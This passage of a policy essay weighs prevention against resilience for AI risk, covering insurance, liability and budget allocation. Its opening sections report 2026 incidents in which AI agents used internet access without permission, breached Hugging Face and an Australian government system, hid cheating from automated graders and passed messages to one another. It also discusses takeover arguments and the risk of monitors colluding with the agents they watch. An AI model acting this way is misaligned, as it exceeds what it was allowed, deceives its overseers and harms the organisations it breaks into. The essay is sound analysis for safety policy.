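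Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports earlier signs. In May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and decided the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised one of its internal services. It took the service offline but resumed its cyber tests two days later.

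Afterwards, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work, aiming to notify staff of worrying activity within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but a monitor looks better when its designers already know what it has to find. The rule to pause when in doubt may matter more, because on 27 June the wrong decision was made despite a working alert. AI agents can also do a lot in an hour. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 actions, mostly over one weekend, or a few hundred an hour.

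In Australia the delays were much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs them from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It then took 29 days to email a public address for security tips. The agency that runs Medicare opened the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The whole delay was up to 92 days, and up to 83 of them passed before OpenAI sent the email, so closer monitoring of the inbox in Canberra would have helped only a little.

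OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information, but the prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). His government now plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Notification, the step that failed most clearly, has changed least. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, but on this point they only ask officials to consider a deadline for reporting such incidents (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

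Both incidents look like deviations, and fairly mild ones. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and only simulated its destructive commands. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to hide cheating from automated graders, but it saw little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. An AI system that tried to hide from people would have been harder to catch. Containment was also unusually easy because the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved, which mostly disrupted OpenAI's own work and did not require officials to consider a measure as disruptive as cutting off a city's power.

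### The argument that resilience fails

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would lose a conflict with an AI system much more intelligent than they are. They reason that training shapes a system's behaviour without letting anyone specify its goals, so a superhuman AI would probably end up with goals that nobody intended. It could pursue almost any such goal better if it had more resources and people couldn't switch it off.

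Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superhuman AI would win. Someone who plays a strong chess program can be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves. A list of the ways an AI might win includes only those that people have thought of. A superhuman AI could also hide its intentions until it was ready to act. Researchers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, so the first system strong enough would be the first real test. If the methods failed then, nobody could repair them and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments have to stop the development of superhuman AI worldwide.

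A threat from the AI system itself is a serious problem for resilience, which depends on surviving a failure and learning from it. Helen Toner's strategy of using the delay before a capability spreads covers misuse but not an AI takeover. The strategy relies on the danger staying at a fixed level while defenders catch up, but a takeover would more likely involve one of the most capable systems in existence, and those keep improving.

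The argument is strongest for an AI system far more capable than all the people and other AI systems opposing it, and less convincing for systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The chess comparison also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. A strong program can lose to a mediocre player if it starts without its queen and rooks. Hardening infrastructure is an attempt to put an AI at a similar disadvantage, but nobody knows how large a disadvantage a superhuman AI could overcome.

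### What the replies assume

Some people reply that early incidents will probably be limited, so society will get a chance to learn. The events of 2026 give this some support, because both companies changed their procedures after a breach that did little lasting damage. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take a large risk rather than wait. The reply assumes that dangerous systems will act before they are strong enough to win, that somebody will notice, and that the lessons will still apply to stronger systems. OpenAI's decision on 27 June shows a weakness in the second assumption, because noticing an alert does not help if nobody acts on it. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the third, because a system too weak to win may behave quite differently from one strong enough to win.

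Another reply is that hardened systems make it riskier for an AI to act. Researchers at RAND, on whose work Gruetzemacher builds, propose defences that rest on physical and mathematical limits which no amount of intelligence can remove. An AI system would then have to use less reliable methods, such as persuading people, and would risk exposure each time. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability s, and that defenders notice a failed attempt and shut the system down with probability d. If the system keeps trying until one or the other happens, then

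chance that it eventually succeeds = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × d)

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Defenders catch half of failed attempts | Defenders catch one in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 69% |
| 5% | 10% | 51% |

Halving the chance that an attempt succeeds helps much less if defenders rarely notice failed attempts. The formula also assumes that the AI learns nothing from failing, but a capable adversary would improve with each attempt.

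The reply also assumes that the supposed limits are real. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* explicitly assumes that systems secure today would resist a superintelligent attacker. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 make that assumption harder to accept, especially for robots that rely on coded authorisations. People trust even the newer standards largely because nobody has broken them yet. A switch that physically disconnects a power line is a more reliable limit, as long as the AI cannot persuade the person who controls it.

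The remaining reply is that defenders will have AI systems too. Hugging Face used AI to notice the intrusion and then to reconstruct it in hours rather than the usual days. Against a more dangerous system, the defending AI would have to be nearly as capable as the attacker and stay on the defenders' side. One proposal is to build an AI to hunt down a rogue one, but Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably need as much freedom as its target, in which case people would have two powerful systems to control.

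Defenders also cannot be sure that an AI system will act against one closely related to it. In the OpenAI tests, agents working on separate tasks began passing information to one another without being asked. OpenAI lists these messages among the causes of the incident, because they led other agents away from their assigned goals. A monitor built from the same model as the agents it watches might share their faults or respond to their messages. A monitor from another developer reduces that risk if defenders arrange it in advance. After closed models refused to help Hugging Face with its investigation, it advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack.

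## How to divide effort between prevention and resilience

Safeguards at AI companies, backups at hospitals and warehouses of respirators all compete for the same money and skilled staff. Economists have studied a simpler version of this choice between prevention and resilience since the 1970s.

### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished two ways to deal with a possible loss besides buying insurance. Self-protection lowers the probability of the loss, and self-insurance lowers its size. Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt (2010), in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods*, give the example of a homeowner who can install an alarm to make a burglary less likely, or buy a safe to limit what a burglar can take.

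Preventing the release of a dangerous AI model is self-protection, and recovery is self-insurance. Defence is harder to classify. Patching a hospital's software counts as self-protection because it makes a first harm less likely, although it does nothing to keep the model from escaping. Economists such as Courbage, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Prevention and Precaution*, use "prevention" for both kinds of effort, which can confuse people reading across fields.

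Prevention and resilience have opposite effects on the worst outcome. Suppose a household has $100,000 and faces a 10% chance of losing half of it. For $1,000 it can buy either an alarm that halves the chance (prevention) or a safe that halves the loss (resilience). Each cuts the expected loss from $5,000 to $2,500. But if the loss happens anyway, the household has $49,000 left with the alarm, slightly less than if it had done nothing, and $74,000 with the safe.

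A cautious society should prefer reducing the harm a disaster would do to making the disaster less likely. Lohse and colleagues show that when people become more averse to risk, the efficient level of public self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, rises, while the efficient level of self-protection, which reduces its probability, may rise or fall. Caution, which people often cite as a reason to favour prevention, is a good reason only when nothing can make the loss much smaller.

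### Equal proportional cuts

To divide a budget, a planner can shorten the earlier formula for expected harm to three factors:

expected loss = chance of release × chance of harm, given release × size of harm

Suppose the chance of release is 40%, the chance that a release causes harm is 50%, and the loss if it does is $100 billion. The expected loss is then $20 billion, and cutting any one of the three figures by a tenth saves $2 billion. Equal cuts in percentage points save different amounts. Lowering the chance of release by four points, to 36%, saves $2 billion, but lowering the chance of harm by four points, to 46%, saves only $1.6 billion. A planner should therefore compare proportional cuts.

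If another $1 million spent on guarding model weights would cut the chance of release by 2% of its current value, and the same sum spent on backups would cut the size of the harm by 1%, money should move from backups to guarding weights. The best security measures get used up first, so each further million buys less. The planner should stop moving money when the last unit buys the same proportional cut everywhere. If P, H and S are the three factors and x, y and z are the amounts spent on them,

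−(1/P) × dP/dx = −(1/H) × dH/dy = −(1/S) × dS/dz

A factor gets nothing if even its first unit of money would buy a smaller proportional cut than the last unit spent elsewhere.

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) reach the same rule for risks that could kill everyone. Their three layers are preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. They call only the last layer "resilience", and have in mind people in isolated places or with years of stored food. They suggest asking which layer's chance of failure can be halved the most times with the money available.

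Some layers of defence are not worth funding against a particular risk. People might deflect a large asteroid, or store enough food to live through the aftermath, but once it hits they can do little to keep the damage local. The chance of failure in that middle layer is close to 100% and very hard to halve, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on it. Preventing the release of AI with general hacking skill is probably about as hard today. Open-weight models have recently reached each new level of skill within months, so the chance of release over a few years is close to 100%. Release may still be far from certain for AI that can design a new pathogen.

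Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large budget should usually be split among all three layers (prevention, response and resilience), because each has some cheap improvements, while a small budget may be best spent on a single layer. They consider only the risk of extinction. A planner who also cares about smaller disasters has reason to favour the earlier layers, which are used more often.

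### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers illustrates the rule. It combines the chance and size of harm into one factor, which resilience reduces. Spending is x on prevention and y on resilience, with x + y = 2. With no spending on either, the expected loss is 1.

chance of release = f + (1 − f)e^(−x)

remaining loss, if there is a release = e^(−0.5y)

Here f is the part of the chance of release that no amount of prevention can remove, perhaps because some developers are outside any agreement. One unit of prevention removes about 63% of the rest, while one unit of resilience removes about 39% of the loss, so prevention is more effective per unit against the risk it can reduce.

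| Unavoidable chance of release (f) | Best split (prevention, resilience) | Loss with best split | Loss with prevention alone | Loss with resilience alone | Loss with equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.85, 1.15 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0, 2 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The rule of equal proportional cuts explains the pattern. Resilience always offers a proportional cut at a rate of 0.5. Prevention offers a rate equal to the avoidable share of the remaining chance of release:

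(1 − f)e^(−x) ÷ (f + (1 − f)e^(−x))

This equals 0.5 when the avoidable part has shrunk to the size of the unavoidable part. With f = 0.3, the avoidable part starts at 0.7 and falls to 0.3 when x = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. With f = 0.6, it starts at 0.4, already below the unavoidable part, so no effort goes to prevention. With f = 0, there is no unavoidable part, so all the effort goes to prevention.

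The best split depends on the total budget as well as on f. With f = 0.3, the first 0.85 goes to prevention and the rest goes to resilience. A budget of 0.5 would go entirely to prevention, while a budget of 4 would put 3.15 into resilience. Advice to spend a fixed share on prevention therefore makes little sense unless it also specifies the total budget.

In practice, nobody knows f. Suppose a planner thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6. Expected loss is linear in f, so the best split is the one for the average, 0.3. If f turns out to be 0, the loss under that split is 0.24, compared with 0.14 under the best split for that case. If f is 0.6, the loss is 0.43 instead of 0.37. The split still does better on average than prevention alone or resilience alone, so uncertainty about whether prevention can work is a reason to put effort into both.

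Finding the exact best split matters less than avoiding a large mistake. At f = 0.3, an equal split does almost exactly as well as the best one. The worst mistake in the table is to put all effort into prevention when most releases are unavoidable, which leaves a loss of 0.65 when 0.37 was possible.

### Delay and losses beyond repair

The example allocates nothing to prevention at f = 0.6 partly because it treats a late release as no better than an early one. Suppose a release is certain, but each year before it defenders complete work that cuts the eventual damage by a further 20%. A two-year delay then reduces the damage to 0.8², or 64%, of what it would have been, even though it doesn't make release less likely. If nobody funds the defenders' work, the same delay only postpones the damage. Delay and resilience therefore make each other more valuable.

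The model also overstates what resilience can achieve. It assumes that enough spending can shrink any loss towards zero, but some losses are permanent. Backups can restore patient records, for example, but they can't bring back patients who have died. Suppose that a fifth of the loss is beyond any defence or repair, so the remaining loss is 0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.5y). With f = 0.3, the best split moves from 0.85 on prevention and 1.15 on resilience to about 1.4 on prevention and 0.6 on resilience. Resilience alone now leaves a loss of 0.49, which is worse than the 0.39 from prevention alone.

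Extinction is the extreme case. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a society deciding whether to develop transformative AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year. Under its baseline assumptions, society should go ahead only if the immediate chance of extinction is below 0.28%. The exact threshold deserves little weight because it depends heavily on how much extra wealth adds to well-being and how much society values the future. But the low figure shows why people who think loss of control is likely have little interest in balancing prevention with resilience.

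### Broad measures and weak links

Many resilience measures also help against ordinary threats, so a $10 million programme that prevents only $6 million of AI-enabled harm is still a good investment if it also prevents $8 million of other harm. Prevention by holding back a model blocks every misuse of it, including those nobody has thought of, but it also blocks the good uses. The calculation should therefore include the harm to security teams that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

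Equal proportional cuts can mislead when a defence is only as good as its weakest part. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each family builds its own stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so making the others higher achieves nothing. DNA screening is partly like this, since an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Recruiting one more supplier may add almost no safety until the last few join, and then it adds a great deal. A planner who compares only small steps could give up just before the spending starts to reduce risk, and should instead compare the cost of getting all suppliers to screen with the benefit of complete screening.

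Prevention can also fail because of a single developer, as the earlier calculation with thirty developers showed. A country can often complete a resilience measure on its own, for example by requiring every domestic DNA supplier to screen orders, while prevention may depend on AI developers abroad. But some resilience measures, such as patching systems at every small water utility, have far more potential points of failure than there are frontier developers.

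### Catastrophes that interact

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that society cannot judge very large dangers one at a time. In its simplest example, two catastrophes will each certainly halve consumption at a future date unless society averts them. If there were only one, people would give up at most 33% of their consumption, now and at that date, to avert it. With two, they would give up 40% to avert one, because losing half of what they have hurts more when the other catastrophe has already made them poorer. They would give up 60% to avert both, rather than 80%, because each sacrifice makes the next one harder to bear.

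Suppose that averting either of two catastrophes costs 35% of consumption. Averting either one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since people would pay up to 40%. But after paying to avert one, they would give up at most 33% of their remaining consumption to avert the other, so they do best by averting only one. In an example with three catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck find that the best choice can be to avert the second and third, although society would choose the first if it could avert only one.

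This is less of a problem for current AI budgets, because Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary test for projects that are few and small relative to the economy, and a few billion dollars is tiny beside a world economy of more than $100 trillion. The result would matter for a worldwide halt to AI development that gave up a large share of future growth. The finding that other dangers raise the value of averting this one applies to projects of any size.

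One disaster can also weaken the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted extra planes to the airport, and the congestion blocked the taxi routes that normally kept planes apart. A cyberattack on hospitals during an outbreak would likewise increase deaths from the disease. Spending on hospital security would therefore reduce losses from both the cyberattack and the outbreak, and a planner who assessed each threat separately would undervalue it.

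### Whether resilience weakens the will to prevent

Some critics fear that good defences would create moral hazard, in which AI developers and governments take more risk because the defences limit the consequences. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a template for arguing that a model is safe to release, shows how this could happen. Its argument relies on safeguards, but it notes that a developer might instead argue that society has become robust enough for the model to be safe on balance even if people misuse it.

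That argument is sound if the estimates are right. A homeowner with a very good safe can sensibly buy a cheaper alarm. The danger is that a developer takes credit for defences that do not exist in practice, or that other people have to pay for.

Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, give a theoretical reason why governments in particular might neglect prevention. They imagine an island that can build dykes to make floods rarer and stockpile food for flood years. If floods come every second year, the island must set aside 100 pounds of food each dry year to have 100 pounds ready for each flood. If dykes make floods come every sixth year, it needs to set aside only 20 pounds each dry year, and if every eleventh, only 10. Dykes therefore reduce the amount of food the island must set aside each dry year, but an agency that builds only dykes may ignore this saving because it appears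 in another agency's budget. If the stockpile covers the whole loss at a fair price, the dyke-building agency will see no reason to build any dykes.

Ihori and McGuire call this "self-inflicted moral hazard" and conclude that governments tend to give too much attention to softening losses and too little to preventing them. Their argument is theoretical and presents no data. The problem they describe comes from poor coordination, so one body that weighed both budgets could correct it. The warning still fits AI policy well. If chip export controls give a cybersecurity agency an extra year to protect hospitals, the agency has no reason to support the budget of the officials who run those controls.

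Experience with floods suggests that prevention can also weaken resilience. A levee corresponds more closely to prevention than to recovery because it makes floods less likely. Geographers use the term "levee effect" for people's tendency to build more on land they believe is safe. Raymond Burby wrote in 2006 that when engineers justified new levees around New Orleans after a hurricane in 1965, 79% of the expected benefits came from new development that the levees would make possible. Hurricane Katrina flooded much of the city in 2005. Similarly, a hospital may neglect its backups because it trusts AI companies' safeguards.

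Flood insurance is a better test of whether reducing people's losses makes them careless. In 2017, Paul Hudson and colleagues studied surveys of households in Germany and the United States and found no sign that insured households took fewer precautions. Careful people may be more likely to buy insurance, which could hide some carelessness that insurance causes.

In climate policy, the fear of moral hazard once kept adaptation off the agenda. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that believing people could adapt to almost anything was a kind of laziness. Later experiments mostly don't support the fear of moral hazard. A 2021 study by Jan Urban and colleagues in four countries found that adaptation and mitigation did not undermine each other. Christine Merk and colleagues told some Germans about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Those people then spent more of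 their own money offsetting emissions than people who had not heard of it.

Other experiments did find a trade-off. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported in 2019 that people became less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a painless measure, enrolling households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when people learned how little the painless measure would achieve. This suggests being frank about the limits of resilience measures rather than withholding them. But all these studies concern households and voters, and a company racing to release its next model may behave differently.

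If resilience halves the damage from a release, society is worse off only if the chance of release more than doubles. That cannot happen when the chance is already above one half, but carelessness could quite conceivably raise a 5% chance above 10%. Moral hazard is therefore a weak objection to hardening networks against hacking tools that are bound to spread, and a more serious objection to building resilience against the rarest biological capabilities.

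*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) raises a related worry about who carries the burden. It notes that technology companies have used the word "resilience" in promotional material and to argue against regulation, and that the word can make AI's progress seem inevitable while everyone else has to adjust. This objection is much weaker if the companies pay for the adjustment.

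### What funders are spending

The largest pledge comes from the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience in 2025. As of that December, it had not said how quickly it would spend the money, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, counts the whole sum as resilience funding, but an unknown share, possibly far more than half, will go to curing diseases.

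Actual grants are much smaller. In March 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across four programmes, including resilience. Later that year, *Resilience in the age of AI* (Zaremba, 2026) put the resilience grants then being finalised at more than $130 million, about 0.5% of the $25 billion. A single health data programme, announced that September in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), received about as much.

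Some of the $130 million will also fund work that most of the field would not call resilience. Zaremba lists four areas: biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Model safety work is largely prevention, and the effects on young people are a separate problem. The cyber defence plans are well targeted because they favour organisations that cannot afford to protect themselves.

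| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million in grants (2026) | Biological and cyber defence, model safety, young people |
| OpenAI, the company | $1 billion (announced September 2026) | Cheaper access to its cyber models, with training and support |
| UK AI Security Institute | £8.5 million (announced 2024) | Research on protecting society from AI risks |
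| UK AI Security Institute and partners | More than £15 million (announced 2025) | Research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals |
| US government | $1 billion over four years from 2022 | Cybersecurity of state and local governments |
| US government | About $980 million in 2024 | National stockpile of medical supplies |
| US government | About $190 million in 2024 | The bureau that runs export controls of all kinds |

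These sums are not directly comparable. Part of the $1 billion in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* is a discount on the company's own software. Providing that software costs OpenAI less than the list price, and a water utility cannot use the discount to hire anyone. The three American budget lines serve many purposes and would exist without AI.

Most of the cost of prevention never appears in a budget, so the table's totals, which are far higher for resilience, understate what prevention costs. Chip makers lose sales to export controls, and AI companies pay for safeguards and lose income when they delay a release. *The Economics of p(doom)* calls underinvestment in AI safety "colossal" and cites an estimate that people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. One foundation's grants now exceed that amount. Spending may still be far too low compared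 with what companies invest in AI. But to judge the split between prevention and resilience, a planner needs to know what another million dollars would achieve in each, which total spending doesn't show.

### Measuring what the money buys

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, by Gandhi and colleagues, is one attempt to find out where a country is weak. It measures vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability means background conditions such as dependence on digital services or the health of the population. Indicators of coping capacity include medical stockpiles and the share of organisations that install patches, and indicators of adaptive capacity include the training of security specialists.

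Gandhi and colleagues tested a framework on Australia and found that the country could improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of purchases that could help make chemical or biological weapons, and the government's own cybersecurity. About a year later, an AI agent broke into an Australian government portal. The incident supports spending some money on government cybersecurity, though one incident does not validate the framework.

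The trial also showed how hard it is to score a country. Gandhi and colleagues could not say whether Australia's capacity was good enough, because there was no agreed standard of adequate resilience. They found no cybersecurity index with useful detail. For biology they relied on the Global Health Security Index, whose overall scores predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly or well depending on the method. They present their framework as a preliminary input to planning, which seems right, because planners can use it to find an empty stockpile but not to estimate how much harm a fuller one would prevent.

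Simons and colleagues also use the framework to assess what a company contributes. A company that sells AI agents widely makes society more vulnerable to their failures. But it can add coping capacity by giving customers tools to notice and stop a malfunctioning agent, and adaptive capacity by discouraging risky uses and publishing what it learns from failures. They tried the method on Microsoft's public documents. Such documents are better evidence of what a company promises than of what it does, so records of real incidents would make the assessment more convincing.

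Direct tests produce data closer to what officials need to apply the allocation rule. If a hospital group takes ten days to restore its records in an exercise, then spends $1 million and takes eight days in a second exercise, it has cut the length of an outage by 20%. Officials can compare that with what $1 million achieved elsewhere. No similar exercise exists for prevention, because a year without incidents at an AI company may reflect good security or good luck. Better data on resilience could therefore shift budgets towards it simply because its results are easier to show.

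### Why markets provide too little resilience

Bengio and colleagues attribute underinvestment to benefits being spread so widely that each organisation has little reason to pay. Suppose an IT supplier serves 200 clinics, and a $300,000 security upgrade would save each clinic $3,000. The total benefit is $600,000, twice the cost, but no clinic will spend $300,000 to save $3,000. Every clinic would gain if they split the bill at $1,500 each, but each would gain even more if the others paid and it did not.

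Lohse and colleagues express this as a general condition, that an efficient society keeps spending on a shared protection until the benefit of one more unit to everyone combined equals its cost. People acting alone free-ride and spend less, because each stops when their own benefit equals the cost. In the paper's model, access to private insurance lowers spending on shared protection further, because insured people care less about the loss, but free-riding always has the larger effect.

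Linked networks add another problem, which Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described in 2003. Suppose two firms have connected computers, a break-in costs a firm $300,000, and protection costs $57,000. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a direct break-in and a 10% chance of passing one to its partner. The table gives each firm's expected cost, including protection.

| | Partner is protected | Partner is unprotected |
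|---|---|---|
| Firm buys protection | $57,000 | $87,000 |
| Firm does not | $60,000 | $84,000 |

A firm saves money by buying protection if its partner is protected. If the partner is not, the firm saves $3,000 by staying unprotected too, because its own protection cannot stop threats that come through their connection. Two sensible firms can therefore remain stuck with costs of $84,000 each, when each would pay $57,000 if both bought protection. A rule or subsidy that gets one firm to buy protection makes it worthwhile for the other, so a modest intervention can lead both to buy it.

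Visible protection can send attackers elsewhere. If a bank hardens its website, a criminal may just attack another bank. Some private security spending therefore shifts harm to others without reducing it, so a government should favour measures that make attacks fail everywhere, such as repairing shared software.

### Liability, insurance and procurement

Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, which could give AI developers a reason to guard their weights and IT suppliers a reason to protect their customers. It works poorly for the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $50 billion creates a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the most the company can expect to pay is $500 million, so it has reason to take only a twentieth of the danger into account. Courts would also struggle to trace an attack to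 a particular open-weight model that thousands of people had copied and modified.

Insurance can help if the premium depends on the customer's precautions. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, cites Ehrlich and Becker's surprising result that insurance can encourage self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, even though it replaces self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller. Suppose a hospital buys $10 million of cover at a premium equal to the expected loss. If the chance of a full claim is 2% a year, the premium is $200,000. If requiring a second proof of identity at login halves that chance, and the insurer checks that the hospital does this, the hospital saves $100,000 a year. It would not get this saving if every hospital paid the same premium.

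A hospital that expects an insurance payout after an attack has less reason to buy backups, yet the payout does not help it treat patients while its computers are down. Insurers could correct this by requiring customers to practise restoring their records, which would also reduce claims by shortening outages.

Insurers are less eager to cover AI itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that some have begun to exclude AI-related harms from their policies, while others offer special cover for them. It urges governments to decide quickly whether to allow these exclusions, because companies that don't know who will bear a loss have little reason to reduce it. If businesses knew they carried the risk, they would have a financial reason to prefer AI models that outside auditors had checked.

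Catastrophic harm is especially hard to insure because one released model could cause claims from thousands of customers at once. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring insurance only for the few developers at the frontier and only against specified catastrophic risks, with coverage limits of roughly $2 billion or more. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurance company it owned, and the policy would have to cover the kinds of threat that insurers usually exclude.

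Insurers may be unwilling to sell such policies. To keep that from halting AI development, the proposal suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear power operators did. If that failed, governments could threaten to make insurance companies cover the risk together. A mutual would also give developers a reason to inspect each other's security, since each would have to help pay for the others' accidents. But $2 billion is a small part of a $1 trillion loss, and the requirement would not apply to developers in countries that had not adopted it.

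Governments can also use their purchasing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that they buy only from frontier developers with explicit insurance for AI-related risks, but acknowledges that this would not be enough because some developers sell nothing to governments. Purchasing power may be more effective for resilience. Public hospitals and water utilities buy a lot of software and equipment, and could require secure default settings, updates for the whole life of a machine, and proof that a service can run without its AI provider. Suppliers that change a product to meet these requirements will often sell the same version to other customers.

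All of these incentives work through somebody who sells a product or can pay a claim. Nobody can charge the public for sequencing sewage at an airport, and a small water utility with no security staff cannot respond to a lower insurance premium. The government has to fund work like this directly, every year.
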